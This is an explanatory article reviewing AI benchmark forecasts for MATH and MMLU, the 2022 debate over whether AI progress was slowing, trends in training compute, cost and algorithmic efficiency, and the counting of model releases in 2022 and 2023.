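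The group also listed specific ways to improve Minerva, the most promising of which was a better method of choosing among its solutions. The 62-billion-parameter model produced a correct answer with sound reasoning at least once in 256 attempts on at least 68% of problems, but voting picked the right answer on only 43%. More technical training might add 5 points, a better-trained base model 4, and better prompting 3 to 5. Altogether, the group expected a gain of about 21 points if a large company made a serious attempt, which again gave 71%.

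Steinhardt also considered the possibility that nobody would try to improve on MATH. He counted six general language models since the start of 2019 that had set records across a broad range of tasks, or about 1.7 a year. If such models arrive at random at that rate, the chance of a year without one is e^−1.7, or 18%. After allowing for work aimed specifically at mathematics, he put the chance of no significant progress on MATH at 12%. He settled on a median forecast of 73% accuracy, partly because the median on the forecasting website Metaculus was 74%.

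| Benchmark | Hypermind median, July 2022 | Steinhardt's median | Best score, 30 June 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 64.1% | 73% | 69.6% |
| MMLU | 72.5% | 82% | 86.4% |

Steinhardt's median forecasts missed by about three points on MATH and four on MMLU, compared with 38 and 10 for the contest's forecasts a year earlier. In *AI Forecasting Two Years In* (2023), he reports that the MATH result fell at the 41st percentile of his distribution and the MMLU result at the 66th. He judged that Metaculus had done slightly better than he had.

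The comparison makes Steinhardt's forecasts look somewhat better than they were. After Minerva, a model could gain at most another 50 points on MATH, and his 80% range, from 55% to 90%, covered 35 of them. The comparison also rests on only two questions, and Steinhardt himself judged any ambiguous MATH result. The record of 69.6% came from a fine-tuned GPT-4 described in an OpenAI paper. The same paper reported a better way to choose among solutions that added about 10 points, but it used training data that the question did not allow. Counting it would have brought the score to about 80%, still inside his range.

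His reasoning was mostly sound. He had expected the MMLU gains to come from general improvements in language models, and they came from GPT-4, which was not trained specifically for the benchmark. For MATH, he had listed larger models and better written-out reasoning as sources of improvement, and he later credited both with much of the gain. He had overlooked that newer models would also train on more general text.

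Hypermind's forecasters badly underestimated progress on MMLU for the second year in a row, and this time a short calculation would have helped. Minerva scored 75.0% on the science and mathematics subjects, which make up 19 of the 57, while Chinchilla, which held the overall record, scored 54.9% on them. Using Minerva for those subjects and Chinchilla for the rest would raise the overall score by (75.0 − 54.9) × 19/57, or 6.7 points, to 74.2%. Hypermind's median forecast for a year later was lower than this combined score. Google's Flan-PaLM passed the forecast in October 2022 with 75.2%.

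### Why the first forecasts missed

In September 2021, forecasters had very little to extrapolate from, because MATH was about six months old and its scores came from a single paper that reported mainly on GPT-2 and GPT-3. A commenter on Steinhardt's first review argued that with so little evidence, forecasters should have given even a score of 80% more than a 5% chance. The commenter, who admitted to having hindsight, cited LAMBADA, where the record rose from 7.3% to 49% within a year of the benchmark's introduction. This is a good argument for wider ranges, but not for a median anywhere near 50%.

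Hypermind's website limited how spread out a distribution could be, so some forecasters couldn't enter ranges as wide as they wanted. This may explain part of the MMLU miss. Eli Lifland, an experienced forecaster who took part, later gave a 40% chance that, without the limit, his MMLU range would have included the result. He thought it about 90% likely that the MATH result of 50.3% would still have been above his 95th percentile.

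Experienced forecasters and machine learning specialists also underestimated progress, so Hypermind's errors probably weren't due to its forecasters being new to the subject or poorly motivated. To test that explanation, Steinhardt paid about $2,500 for a separate forecast from Samotsvety, a group with a strong record and a particular interest in AI. Its members used software without the limit, yet Minerva's score in 2022 was already at about the 75th percentile of their forecast for MATH in 2026. Steinhardt, who had helped to build MATH, expected slower progress than the contest's forecasters did. At least one person had told his group that the benchmark was pointless because it was so far beyond what models could do. The contest also had no small group of good forecasters who stood out from the rest. In his *Personal forecasting retrospective*, Lifland reports coming 70th out of 146 in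 the 2022 round, slightly above average, despite missing badly on two questions.

The Hypermind forecasters' inexperience with AI explains more of the second year's results, when Steinhardt and Metaculus both did much better than Hypermind on MMLU. Steinhardt provisionally judged that experts in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament later that year were also more accurate than its superforecasters. Knowledge of AI seems to have helped once forecasters had a result like Minerva's to reason from.

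The forecasters did expect faster progress, so anchoring on a slow trend only partly explains their error. Their median forecasts for MATH rose from 12.7% to 21%, 31% and 52%, which is steady growth of about 60% a year and an acceleration in percentage points. Their mistake was to start that growth from the first published score, 6.9%, as if it showed roughly what models could do. A participant in the second year's contest suspected that Hypermind's design encouraged this, since its charts displayed the current record next to the space for the forecast.

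New methods were the main reason MATH scores beat the forecast. The largest PaLM had three times as many parameters as GPT-3 and scored only 8.8%, so the forecast of 12.7% would have been reasonable if developers had only made models bigger. On MMLU, Gopher beat the forecast mainly because it was larger and better trained, without any special technique for the exam. The forecasters underestimated new ideas on MATH and ordinary scaling on MMLU, and wider ranges would have helped with both.

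### Saturation

MATH was close to saturated by the end of 2024. Barnett (2021), in *What will be the best accuracy score on the MATH dataset*, had asked Metaculus users to predict the record as of 1 January 2025, and the question resolved at 94.8%. That is higher than the Olympiad medallist's score and more than 40 points above the 52% that Hypermind's forecasters had expected for mid-2025. Metaculus users' forecasts after Minerva were also too low, with a median of 88% for June 2025.

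MMLU was saturated by April 2025 at the latest, when OpenAI released o3, which Epoch AI credits with a score of 93%. That score matches the median forecast Metaculus users made in July 2022 for June 2025. The vision benchmarks still had plenty of room for improvement when the first forecasts resolved in 2022, with records of 75.3% on the video benchmark and 66.6% on the one with altered pictures.

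Researchers have since written harder mathematics tests. Several recent datasets draw on mathematical research rather than school competitions. *CrowdMath* (2026), for example, collects discussions in which mathematicians work together on unsolved problems.

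## The dispute in 2022 over whether progress was slowing

In the first half of 2022, while Hypermind's forecasts were proving too low, several people who knew the field well argued that AI progress was slowing or soon would. Most of their arguments were about the inputs to progress, such as money, chips and new ideas, rather than test scores. Some of what they wrote about inputs was right, but they also made mistakes, one of which people on the other side of the dispute made too.

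### The cost of staying on trend

*AI and Compute* (Lohn and Musser, 2022), a January paper for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), made the most detailed case. It started from OpenAI's 2018 finding that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, or grown about 11.5-fold a year.

They worked out what it would cost to continue. Their unit was the petaFLOPS-day, the work done in a day by a machine that performs a thousand trillion operations a second. At Google's advertised prices, one petaFLOPS-day cost about $450. GPT-3 took roughly 3,600 of them, or $1.65 million if the chips never idled. (They considered $4.6 million more realistic, but used low prices so as not to exaggerate the problem.)

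| Date | Cost of the largest training run, on trend | Comparable expense |
|---|---|---|
| May 2020 | $9.4 million | – |
| End of 2021 | over $450 million | – |
| October 2022 | $3.5 billion | National Ignition Facility, a fusion laboratory |
| May 2023 | $13 billion | Finding the Higgs boson |
| October 2024 | $450 billion | A year of the Apollo programme, at the same share of today's economy |
| June 2026 | More than $20 trillion | The entire output of the United States |

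If the compute a dollar buys doubled every two years, the last date would move only to May 2027.

Chips would run out at about the same time. Lohn and Musser estimated that data centres received about 35 million AI chips a year. By the end of 2025, a model that followed the trend would need every AI chip in every data centre for three years. If the estimate was ten times too low, the supply would last one more year.

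The largest models had also become too big to fit on one processor. Each copy of Nvidia's Megatron-Turing NLG, which had 530 billion parameters, was spread across 280. The processors had to keep passing results to each other, and the resulting congestion was arguably the main obstacle to building larger models.

Lohn and Musser concluded that the trend in training compute would break within two or three years and might already have broken, since GPT-3 used less than a fifth of what the trend implied for its release date. They still expected AI to improve, but more through efficient algorithms and specialised systems such as AlphaFold, which took only a few weeks to train on 16 of Google's chips. They suggested that GPT-4 was late because OpenAI had turned to adapting GPT-3 for products.

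### Marcus on what scaling leaves out

In March 2022, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus made a different argument in *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*, an essay for the magazine Nautilus. Marcus was a long-standing critic of deep learning, the training of networks with many layers, which all the main models of the period used. He accepted that larger models predicted text better but denied that this measured understanding. He wrote that scaling laws were only observations and might stop holding. He also cited recent work from DeepMind and Google in which larger models gained little in truthfulness, reasoning or common sense.

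Marcus thought AI would also need symbols, meaning explicit representations that a program manipulates by rules, as in algebra. His best example was a 2021 contest to play NetHack, a game that generates a new dungeon each time. A purely symbolic program beat the best deep-learning entries three to one. He also recalled a failed forecast from 2016, when the deep-learning pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said hospitals should stop training radiologists because software would read scans better within five years. By 2022, Marcus wrote, software had not replaced a single radiologist.

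Evidence against Marcus's argument about reasoning came less than four months later, when Minerva solved half the problems in MATH without the symbolic machinery he thought necessary. Plain PaLM had done badly on the same problems despite its size, so he had a point that scale alone was doing little for mathematical reasoning. But he was wrong to treat this as a limit of deep learning, because better training data and written-out working were enough to overcome it.

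Marcus later told Communications of the ACM that the essay was about why scaling would not lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually meaning AI that matches people across most mental work. That is a narrower claim than the title suggests. Later gains alone cannot show whether it is true, because developers changed their methods as well as scaling up.

### An argument from weightlifting

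In May, a first-year doctoral student working on machine-learning systems posted an essay that compared the field to a weightlifter who has discovered an exercise that uses the strongest muscles. The lifter quickly moves up to heavier weights without getting any stronger. The exercise stood for the transformer, the network design behind GPT-3 and most of its successors, which runs very efficiently on AI chips.

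According to the student, the research advances that made large models possible all dated from 2018 or earlier: the transformer, a better way to split a model across chips, and training on unlabeled data. Since then, rich companies had mostly applied the same methods to new problems on a larger scale. That could not go on for long, because chips were improving more slowly, a top training run already cost about $10 million, and nobody was yet willing to spend billions. The student expected many new applications but slower gains in the areas that researchers had studied most. The essay was a lightly edited first draft, and the student presented it as a general feeling rather than a watertight argument.

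Gwern Branwen replied with a restatement that the student called spot on. In his version, computing had become cheap long before anyone used much of it to train networks, and a few inventions then let companies use up the surplus, which would not come back. PaLM was therefore about as large as models would get for the foreseeable future, and progress would again have to wait for research ideas, which arrive unpredictably. This restatement was more useful than the original because it included a prediction about PaLM that anyone could check.

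Another commenter agreed that a handful of old ideas had produced all these results, but concluded that large gains don't require many new ideas, and that a single new one might keep progress going for years. Someone else suggested that innovation might have slowed because the transformer worked for almost everything, in which case a shortage of new designs was a sign that advanced AI was closer. Another reply was that useful models would earn money, which would pay for larger models.

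In *Nature of progress in Deep Learning*, Andrej Karpathy (2022) described an earlier case that supports these replies. AlexNet, the network that made deep learning popular in 2012, used a design and training method that a researcher from 1989 would have recognised. Karpathy gave most of the credit to the thousands of engineers who improved chips, storage and software between 1989 and 2012. If the field normally advances this way, a few years without a new fundamental idea are weak evidence of a slowdown, but a slowdown in computing would matter a great deal.

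### Cotra's forecast and its revision

One commenter objected that serious forecasts, such as Ajeya Cotra's, already allowed for the surplus running out. Cotra worked at the foundation Open Philanthropy, and her *Draft report on AI timelines* (2020) estimated when someone could afford to train transformative AI, meaning AI with an impact comparable to the Industrial Revolution's. The calculation had three main steps.

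1. **Estimate the compute required with 2020 methods.** Cotra put the human brain at about 10¹⁵ operations a second and allowed an artificial network ten times more. A network of that size might have 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters and need about 10¹³ pieces of training data. The total then depends on how long the model must act before it finds out whether it did well, which could be a second for predicting text or years for scientific research. Cotra gave weight to a wide range of lengths and to other comparisons, including all the computation done by animal brains during evolution.
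2. **Reduce the requirement over time.** Better algorithms would halve it every two to three years.
3. **Estimate what a developer could afford.** The price of compute would halve every two and a half years. Spending on the largest run would reach $1 billion in 2025 and then double about every two years, up to roughly 1% of the largest economy's output.

Cotra's median estimate was that the required compute would become affordable in 2052, which she rounded to 2050 for transformative AI itself. She warned that the estimates were "very much in flux".

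In August 2022, Cotra moved her median forecast for transformative AI to about 2040 and raised her probability of it arriving by 2036 from 15% to 35%. The reasons she ranked highest mainly concerned what kind of AI to forecast, rather than how fast AI had progressed. In 2020 she had pictured AI that could do nearly everything a remote worker does. By 2022 she thought it would be enough for AI to automate most AI research, since the resulting systems could help automate the rest. She had also come to think that such AI would not need to learn new skills as efficiently as people do, which made training methods that use less compute more plausible.

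Evidence from the previous two years came lower on the list. Deep learning could have stalled in that time but had not, which made Cotra modestly more confident. Benchmark results had exceeded forecasts, though she was unsure how much weight to give that. She also corrected her estimate of how much compute a dollar bought in 2020, which had been too low by nearly a factor of ten. On the other side, she was surprised that companies had not done more to turn language models into products, though ChatGPT came out less than four months later.

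Cotra agreed that spending could not keep growing so fast. She expected the boom to fade in the 2040s or 2050s, when developers would already be spending tens of billions of dollars on training. She and the student therefore disagreed largely about how far away the limit was.

### Compute kept growing, more slowly

Lohn and Musser were right that the 3.4-month trend would break. In 2024 Epoch AI estimated that GPT-4 had used 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP and that Google's Gemini Ultra, from December 2023, had used 5 × 10²⁵. Both are below the 9 × 10²⁵ or so that the trend implied for the end of 2021. When GPT-4 came out, the trend implied about 80 times as much compute as GPT-4 had used.

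However, growth did not fall back to the rate at which chips improved. In the same analysis, Epoch AI found that growth of four to five times a year best described recent models, although the exact figure depends on the models and years included.

| Models and period | Growth in training compute per year | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Largest runs, 2012 to 2018 (OpenAI's trend) | 11.5× | – |
| Frontier models, 2010 to May 2024 | 5.3× | 4.9–5.7× |
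| Frontier models after about 2018 | 4.2× | 3.6–4.9× |
| The same, counting two AlphaGo systems | 3.3× | 2.8–4.1× |
| Frontier language models after about mid-2020 | 5.0× | 3.1–7.3× |

The two AlphaGo systems, which played the board game Go, used most of their compute to simulate games. They used so much more compute than other systems of their time that counting them makes the later slowdown look sharper. This probably explains why a forum post, *"AI and Compute" trend isn't predictive of what is happening*, found that the compute used in the largest training runs less than doubled between 2018 and 2021, after doubling about ten times in the previous three years.

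Epoch AI also tentatively explains the slowdown around 2018. Until then, experiments had been small compared with the computing power available, so developers could grow them quickly. Beyond about 10²² FLOP, they needed large, purpose-built clusters of chips. This is close to Branwen's version of the student's argument, with the surplus of computing power running out about four years before the essay. Compute still grew about fourfold a year afterwards because companies built the clusters.

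The prediction about PaLM failed quickly. By the six-operations rule, PaLM took about 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Less than a year later, GPT-4 used eight times as much. xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP according to Epoch AI, or 200 times as much as PaLM. The student had also written that developers could not repeat the thousandfold growth of the previous four years. If that means compute, it was nearly right, but fivefold annual growth still gives a 625-fold increase over four years, which is far from a stall.

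### Budgets and chips

The statement that nobody would spend billions on a training run was more accurate than the argument it supported. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* (2025) estimates that training the most advanced models costs hundreds of millions of dollars, with spending growing 2.4 times a year. This includes hardware and energy for the training period but not salaries. Five years of growth at that rate from GPT-3's $4.6 million gives about $370 million. Cotra's figure of $1 billion for 2025 was somewhat high, but much closer than a guess that budgets would stay near $10 million.

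Compute could grow faster than spending because it kept getting cheaper. If the compute and spending trends describe the same models, a dollar bought about 1.7 to 2.1 times as much training compute each year as the year before. Lohn and Musser's best case, a doubling every two years, is about 1.4 times a year. They had noted that Nvidia's newest chip offered only 5% more standard operations per dollar than its 2017 chip. They also noted that most of the recent gains came from less precise arithmetic, which they thought was near its practical limits.

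The computing power of AI chips sold each quarter grew roughly sixfold in 2023 and has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI also reports that total investment in AI infrastructure is approaching $1 trillion a year. That is more than double the figure Lohn and Musser gave for a year of the Apollo programme to show how absurd the trend would become. The money also pays for the chips that run finished models, so no single training run costs nearly that much.

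### Chinchilla and the problem of size

At the end of March 2022, between Marcus's essay and the student's, DeepMind published its Chinchilla study. Chinchilla used about as much training compute as Gopher but was a smaller model trained on more data. It had 70 billion parameters and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, or 20 per parameter, while Gopher had 280 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens, about one per parameter. Chinchilla did better on MMLU.

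This made the engineering limit much less pressing. Lohn and Musser had imagined GPT-4 as a model with 17.5 trillion parameters, a hundred times as many as GPT-3, and calculated that training it would take at least 450,000 petaFLOPS-days. That is 3.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP, within a factor of two of the estimate for the real GPT-4. But they had relied on OpenAI's older scaling equations, which favour very large models. Training a model with N parameters on 20 tokens per parameter takes 6 × N × 20N = 120N² operations. At that ratio, the same compute suits a model with about 570 billion parameters, which is 30 times smaller than the one they imagined and far easier to spread over processors. It would need about 11 trillion tokens, so much of the difficulty shifts from splitting up the model to finding enough text.

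Cotra counted Chinchilla as a reason for later dates because her method set the model's size by comparison with the brain, and Chinchilla implied that a model of that size needed more data than she had assumed. A commenter objected that the old training method still worked, so a better one could only bring the date forward. The objection is right if the goal is a given level of performance. Cotra's conclusion follows only if a brain-sized model is necessary and must be trained with the best ratio of data to parameters, and there was little evidence for either assumption.

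### How fast algorithms improved

Algorithmic progress means needing less training compute to reach the same performance. Lohn and Musser thought it was too slow to make up for slower growth in compute. They pointed out that by 2018 a network could match AlexNet with 1/25 of the compute AlexNet used in 2012, a gain of about 1.7 times a year. Cotra started from a similar rate for the same kind of image recognition but lowered it to about 1.3 times a year. She reasoned that researchers can work directly on a benchmark, but not on transformative AI, which nobody has built.

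For language models, both figures were probably far too low. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Scott Alexander (2026) compares Cotra's inputs with later estimates. He finds that she was close on spending and the price of compute, but that algorithms had improved about threefold a year. Over five years, improvement of 1.3 times a year gives a factor of 3.7, while threefold a year gives 243. Alexander attributes the error to measuring progress on matching AlexNet, which had become easy, when progress is faster on harder tasks because more remains to improve. Cotra had written that she spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main input.

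Even the threefold figure is uncertain. A 2026 essay in Epoch AI's newsletter reviews the studies, some of which its author worked on. The studies' central estimates range from 3 to 20 times a year, and the ranges around those estimates run from less than 2 to several hundred. The author's best guess is 10 times, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50.

Developers rarely publish how much compute they used, so comparing a single pair of models can produce an absurd result. GPT-5 performed about as well as Grok 4, came out a month later and used about a fifth of the compute. At that rate, the compute needed for a given level of performance would fall 244 million-fold in a year. Comparing models released further apart gives a more believable estimate. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, from 2025, used about as much training compute as GPT-3 and scores much higher on MMLU, which suggests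 that training efficiency grew by a factor of two to five a year.

It is also unclear how much of this progress comes from new algorithms. The Epoch AI essay attributes a large part to better training data and another part to a few inventions that save more compute as models grow. In one experiment it describes, a transformer needed 6.3 times less compute than an older type of network at a budget of 10¹⁵ FLOP, and 26 times less at 3 × 10¹⁶. Extrapolating to 10²³ FLOP gives a total saving from modern methods of more than 20,000 times, most of it from the transformer and Chinchilla's ratio of data to parameters. That is a large extrapolation, since the experiments stopped at 10¹⁸ FLOP.

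If the result holds, the student was partly right, because much of what looked like a stream of new ideas was the growing benefit of just two, only one of them recent. The result also supports the commenter who replied that large gains need few ideas. But the experiment left out post-training, the further training that teaches a text-predicting model to follow instructions or work through problems. Innovation beyond scale did not stall for long, if it stalled at all. In 2024, developers began training models to reason at length before answering, and the Epoch AI essay cites an estimate that early models of this kind matched others on some science and mathematics tests with about a tenth of the compute.

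It is still unclear how much progress would remain if compute stopped growing. Multiplying fivefold growth in compute by threefold or tenfold growth in efficiency assumes the two are independent. If some efficiency gains appear only at larger scale, a slowdown in compute growth would slow algorithmic progress too, and Lohn and Musser's worry that algorithms could not make up the difference would be more justified than it now appears.

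### Limits that may still arrive

In March 2022, researchers now at Epoch AI agreed with Lohn and Musser that spending on training could not keep growing faster than the economy for many years. CSET returned to the question in *Summary of Scaling AI*, which found that compute for the largest models was growing more slowly at the start of the 2020s than in most of the 2010s. Both findings are consistent with compute growing four to five times a year, which is slower than before but too fast to last indefinitely.

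Epoch AI found that the time developers spend training their largest language models has grown about 1.4-fold each year, which accounts for about a third of the growth in compute since 2018. That source of growth has a fairly clear limit, because runs longer than about nine months make little economic sense when a developer that starts later can use better chips and methods. On current trends, the longest runs will reach nine months around 2027, with a 90% range of 2025 to 2029.

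Without longer runs, annual growth would fall from fivefold to about 3.6-fold unless developers used more chips to compensate. Even that is faster than the 2.5-fold annual growth in the computing power of chips sold, so the largest runs would take a rising share of the world's supply. That can continue for now because the top laboratories do not yet use most AI chips. Once they do, Epoch AI points out, their growth will depend on how fast manufacturers can expand production.

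## The surge in releases in 2022 and 2023

While people argued over whether progress was slowing, companies began releasing models much more often. The table lists ten of the best-known releases from April 2022 to the end of 2023. Some advanced the state of the art, while others gave more people access to an existing ability or matched what another company's model could already do.

| Month | Model | Developer | Main effect |
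|---|---|---|---|
| April 2022 | PaLM | Google | Raised the frontier in language |
| April 2022 | DALL-E 2 | OpenAI | Raised the frontier in making pictures |
| August 2022 | Stable Diffusion | Stability AI and partners | Widened access |
| November 2022 | ChatGPT | OpenAI | Widened access |
| February 2023 | LLaMA | Meta | Copied GPT-3's abilities in a smaller model and widened access |
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | OpenAI | Raised the frontier in language |
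| March 2023 | Claude | Anthropic | Copied an existing ability |
| July 2023 | Llama 2 | Meta | Widened access |
| September 2023 | Mistral 7B | Mistral AI | Widened access |
| December 2023 | Gemini | Google | Roughly matched GPT-4 |

The ten releases span 20 months, so the average gap is just over two months, about half the average gap in the period from GPT-3 to Gopher. But only three of the ten clearly raised the frontier, and the two language models among them, PaLM and GPT-4, came out eleven months apart. The list also favours products the public remembers. It leaves out Chinchilla and Minerva, which set records in 2022 but were available to hardly anyone outside Google and DeepMind.

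At first, few people could use PaLM or DALL-E 2. Google did not give the public access to PaLM until 2023, and OpenAI kept a waiting list for DALL-E 2 until September 2022. Stable Diffusion's developers instead published its weights (the model's trained parameters), so anyone with a good graphics card could run it at home and modify it. ChatGPT was a chat interface to a model from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 series, with extra training for conversation. OpenAI had been selling access to closely related models for months, but ChatGPT was free and easy to use, and a million people signed up within five days.

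Meta's LLaMA came in four sizes. The version with 13 billion parameters beat GPT-3 on most of the benchmarks Meta tried, although GPT-3 had 13 times as many parameters. Meta trained it on a trillion tokens, so by the six-operations rule it took 7.8 × 10²² FLOP, a quarter of GPT-3's compute. Meta offered the weights only to approved researchers, but someone leaked them within about a week. Meta later published Llama 2's weights under a licence that let most companies use them commercially. Mistral AI, a French company about five months old, then released a model with 7 billion parameters that beat the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 on the benchmarks Mistral reported.

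Anthropic, founded by former OpenAI employees, released Claude, an assistant broadly comparable to ChatGPT, on the same day that GPT-4 came out. Google reported that Gemini Ultra, the largest version of Gemini, scored 90.0% on MMLU, against 86.4% for GPT-4. But Gemini Ultra wrote out its reasoning 32 times for each question to get that score. When it was given five examples and answered directly, as GPT-4 had, it scored 83.7%. The public could not use Gemini Ultra until February 2024, so the best available model at the end of 2023 was still one from OpenAI.

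### Yearly counts

Larger datasets also show a surge, but its size varies between them. The *AI Index Report 2026*, from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, has the newest yearly figures for notable models, based on a February 2026 copy of Epoch AI's database.

An earlier edition, the Stanford AI Index's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2024* (2024), also counted foundation models, which are very large models that developers can adapt to many tasks. Most large language models are foundation models, and so are many models that generate pictures or video.

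Two other studies counted models trained with more than 10²³ FLOP. *Tracking large-scale AI models* (Rahman, Owen and You, 2024) reports a search for them carried out for Epoch AI. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) gives what appear to be running totals of 2, 9, 29 and 54 at the end of 2020, 2021, 2022 and 2023. The last row of the table shows the number of new models per year, calculated as the difference between successive totals.

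| Series | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | Growth in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notable models, February 2026 data | 50 | 78 | 91 | 119 | 31% |
| Foundation models, 2024 data | 2 | 27 | 72 | 149 | 107% |
| Models above 10²³ FLOP, April 2024 data | 2 | – | 21 | 42 | 100% |
| Models above 10²³ FLOP, April 2025 data | 2 | 7 | 20 | 25 | 25% |

All four series rose throughout, but in 2023 the slowest grew by a quarter while the fastest more than doubled. The often-repeated claim that the number of new models doubled that year is true of foundation models and the earlier large-scale count, but not of notable models.

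Whether releases went from occasional to weekly also depends on which models are counted. Notable models were already appearing about once a week in 2020, at 50 a year, and by 2023 one appeared every three days. Many of these were specialised and little known outside the field. Models trained on the scale of GPT-3 are closer to what most people have in mind. By Rahman and colleagues' count, these went from two in all of 2020 to one every nine days in 2023.

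The measured growth also depends on the starting year. Stanford HAI's chart shows 68 notable models in 2019, so 2020 was a low year. The annual number of notable models increased 2.4-fold between 2020 and 2023, but only 1.75-fold between 2019 and 2023.

### How later additions changed the counts

The 2024 edition of the Stanford AI Index counted 89 notable models for 2023: 51 from industry, 15 from universities, 21 from collaborations between the two, and two from governments. The 2026 edition counted 119 for the same year, about a third more. Epoch AI therefore found, or reclassified as notable, a net 30 models after the first count.

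This makes the latest figures hard to interpret. The 2026 edition shows 98 notable models for 2024 and 95 for 2025, and Stanford HAI describes this as a decline. However, the 2025 figure dates from February 2026, when late additions had barely begun. The fairest comparison is with the first count for 2023, which was slightly lower, at 89. If the 2025 figure also grows by a third, it will reach about 127, more than the current figure for 2023. The yearly number of notable models may have stopped rising after 2023, but there is little evidence yet that it has fallen.

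In the large-scale data, even the figures for 2020 are unclear. Rahman and colleagues write in their summary that 11 models exceeded 10²³ FLOP in 2020, but in the main text they say two. The two appear to be GPT-3 and Meena, a Google chatbot. Epoch AI's *Large-Scale AI Models* (2024), updated that October, gives a figure of five models "by 2020". That seems to be a running total, which would include two Go-playing systems from 2017 and one later addition. The increase to 42 in 2023 is 21-fold if the 2020 figure is two, but less than fourfold if it is 11.

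### Why the counts rose

Many more organisations were building models. According to the Stanford AI Index, Google released 18 foundation models in 2023, Meta 11, Microsoft 9 and OpenAI 7, which together made up less than a third of the year's 149. At least 68 came from organisations that ranked below the top 15 by number of releases and released no more than a few models each.

Most of the growth came from models with published weights. The number of foundation models that anyone could download rose from 32 in 2022 to 98 in 2023, accounting for 66 of the 77 additional models. The number that developers kept entirely to themselves stayed at 28.

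A model with published weights adds to the count, and so do the models other people make from it. Fine-tuning an existing model costs far less than training one from scratch. In March 2023, for example, researchers at Stanford spent less than $600 turning the smallest LLaMA into Alpaca, a model that followed instructions. Of the 3,731 models in Epoch AI's database in November 2026, 709 were fine-tuned versions of another model.

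The effect is much larger on Hugging Face, a website where anyone can share models. According to Stanford HAI's chart, users uploaded about 31,000 models in the last quarter of 2022 and 102,000 in the last quarter of 2023. Most of these are probably minor variations that few people besides their makers ever used.

Commercial rivalry after ChatGPT is the most popular explanation for the surge. Microsoft added a chatbot to its search engine in February 2023. Google announced its own the same month and opened it to the public in March, when the Chinese company Baidu also presented one. ChatGPT's popularity was evidence of public demand for such products, and it must have led some companies to release models they would otherwise have kept private.

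The surge began before ChatGPT, which came out only a month before the end of 2022. Foundation model releases rose from 27 in 2021 to 72 in 2022, which is faster growth than in 2023. Large models take months to plan and train, so some of those released in early 2023 were also under way before ChatGPT came out. GPT-4, for example, finished training in August 2022. ChatGPT probably sustained the growth and changed what companies did with their models.

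Training a model of a given size was also getting cheaper. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) estimates that the computing power a dollar buys grows by a factor of 1.3 to 1.4 each year, a more cautious figure than the 1.7 to 2.1 implied by Epoch AI's separate trends for compute and spending. Even at 1.3, the same training run costs less than half as much after three years.

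Rahman and colleagues calculate that by the end of 2023, a developer could rent 10²³ FLOP of compute for a few hundred thousand dollars. A start-up or a well-funded university group could afford that. Frontier models, however, were becoming more expensive to train. The Stanford AI Index estimates that GPT-4 used $78 million worth of compute and Gemini Ultra $191 million. Falling prices therefore let many more developers reach the level of GPT-3, but very few could afford to compete with GPT-4.

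### How a fixed threshold makes the count grow

The number of models above a fixed compute threshold can grow quickly even when nothing about the field is accelerating. Suppose that companies release 15 models every year. One uses the most compute, two use a quarter as much, four use a sixteenth and eight use a sixty-fourth. Each year, each model uses four times as much compute as its counterpart the year before. The threshold is 1 unit of compute, defined as the amount the largest model uses in year 1.

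| Year | Compute per model (number of models) | Models at or above 1 | Models with at least a quarter of the largest model's compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 (one), 1/4 (two), 1/16 (four), 1/64 (eight) | 1 | 3 |
| 2 | 4 (one), 1 (two), 1/4 (four), 1/16 (eight) | 3 | 3 |
| 3 | 16 (one), 4 (two), 1 (four), 1/4 (eight) | 7 | 3 |
| 4 | 64 (one), 16 (two), 4 (four), 1 (eight) | 15 | 3 |

The number of models above the threshold rises from 1 in year 1 to 15 in year 4, although companies release the same number of models each year and compute grows at a constant rate. Through year 4, the count in year n is 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2ⁿ⁻¹, or 2ⁿ − 1. It roughly doubles each year because each step down in size has twice as many models. If every step had the same number, the count would rise by that number each year. Growth stops in year 5 because all 15 models already qualify.

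The last column uses a threshold that moves with the largest model, and it stays at three throughout.

Kumar and Manning's figures show a similar contrast in real data. Their totals imply that the number of new models above 10²³ FLOP rose from 2 in 2020 to 7 in 2021, 20 in 2022 and 25 in 2023. They also counted models within a factor of ten of the largest training run. Those counts, which appear to be yearly, were 7, 19, 16 and 11 over the same period. This second measure peaked in 2021 and fell by almost a third in 2023, when the number of foundation models doubled.

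GPT-4 explains much of that fall. Its training used about 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so a model released after it needed at least 2.1 × 10²⁴ to be within a factor of ten of it. PaLM, the largest language model of 2022, would barely have met that threshold. Most of the models in the 2023 surge were far smaller. Rahman and colleagues found that 38 of their 81 large-scale models had downloadable weights, and that 86% of those had used less than 10²⁴ FLOP, under a twentieth of GPT-4's compute.

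Fixed thresholds matter outside research because some laws use them. The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on the developers of models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Only a few models had reached that level by the end of 2023. Kumar and Manning expect between 103 and 306 by the end of 2028. Epoch AI projects that the number of models above 10²⁶ FLOP will grow from about 10 at the start of 2026 to more than 200 by 2030. A regulator who expected the threshold to cover only a handful of leading models would need many more staff than planned, or a higher threshold.

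### What distorts the counts

The number of models in a database depends on what its maintainers count as one model. Meta released Llama 2 in three sizes, each with a base version and a chat version, which could be counted as six models or one. Epoch AI prefers to list only the version that used the most compute, adding others if they are notable in their own right. For its threshold projections, it counted only models with their own training run and found 70 notable ones for 2023. The count of 119 is higher partly because it includes models built on others and partly because it is more recent.

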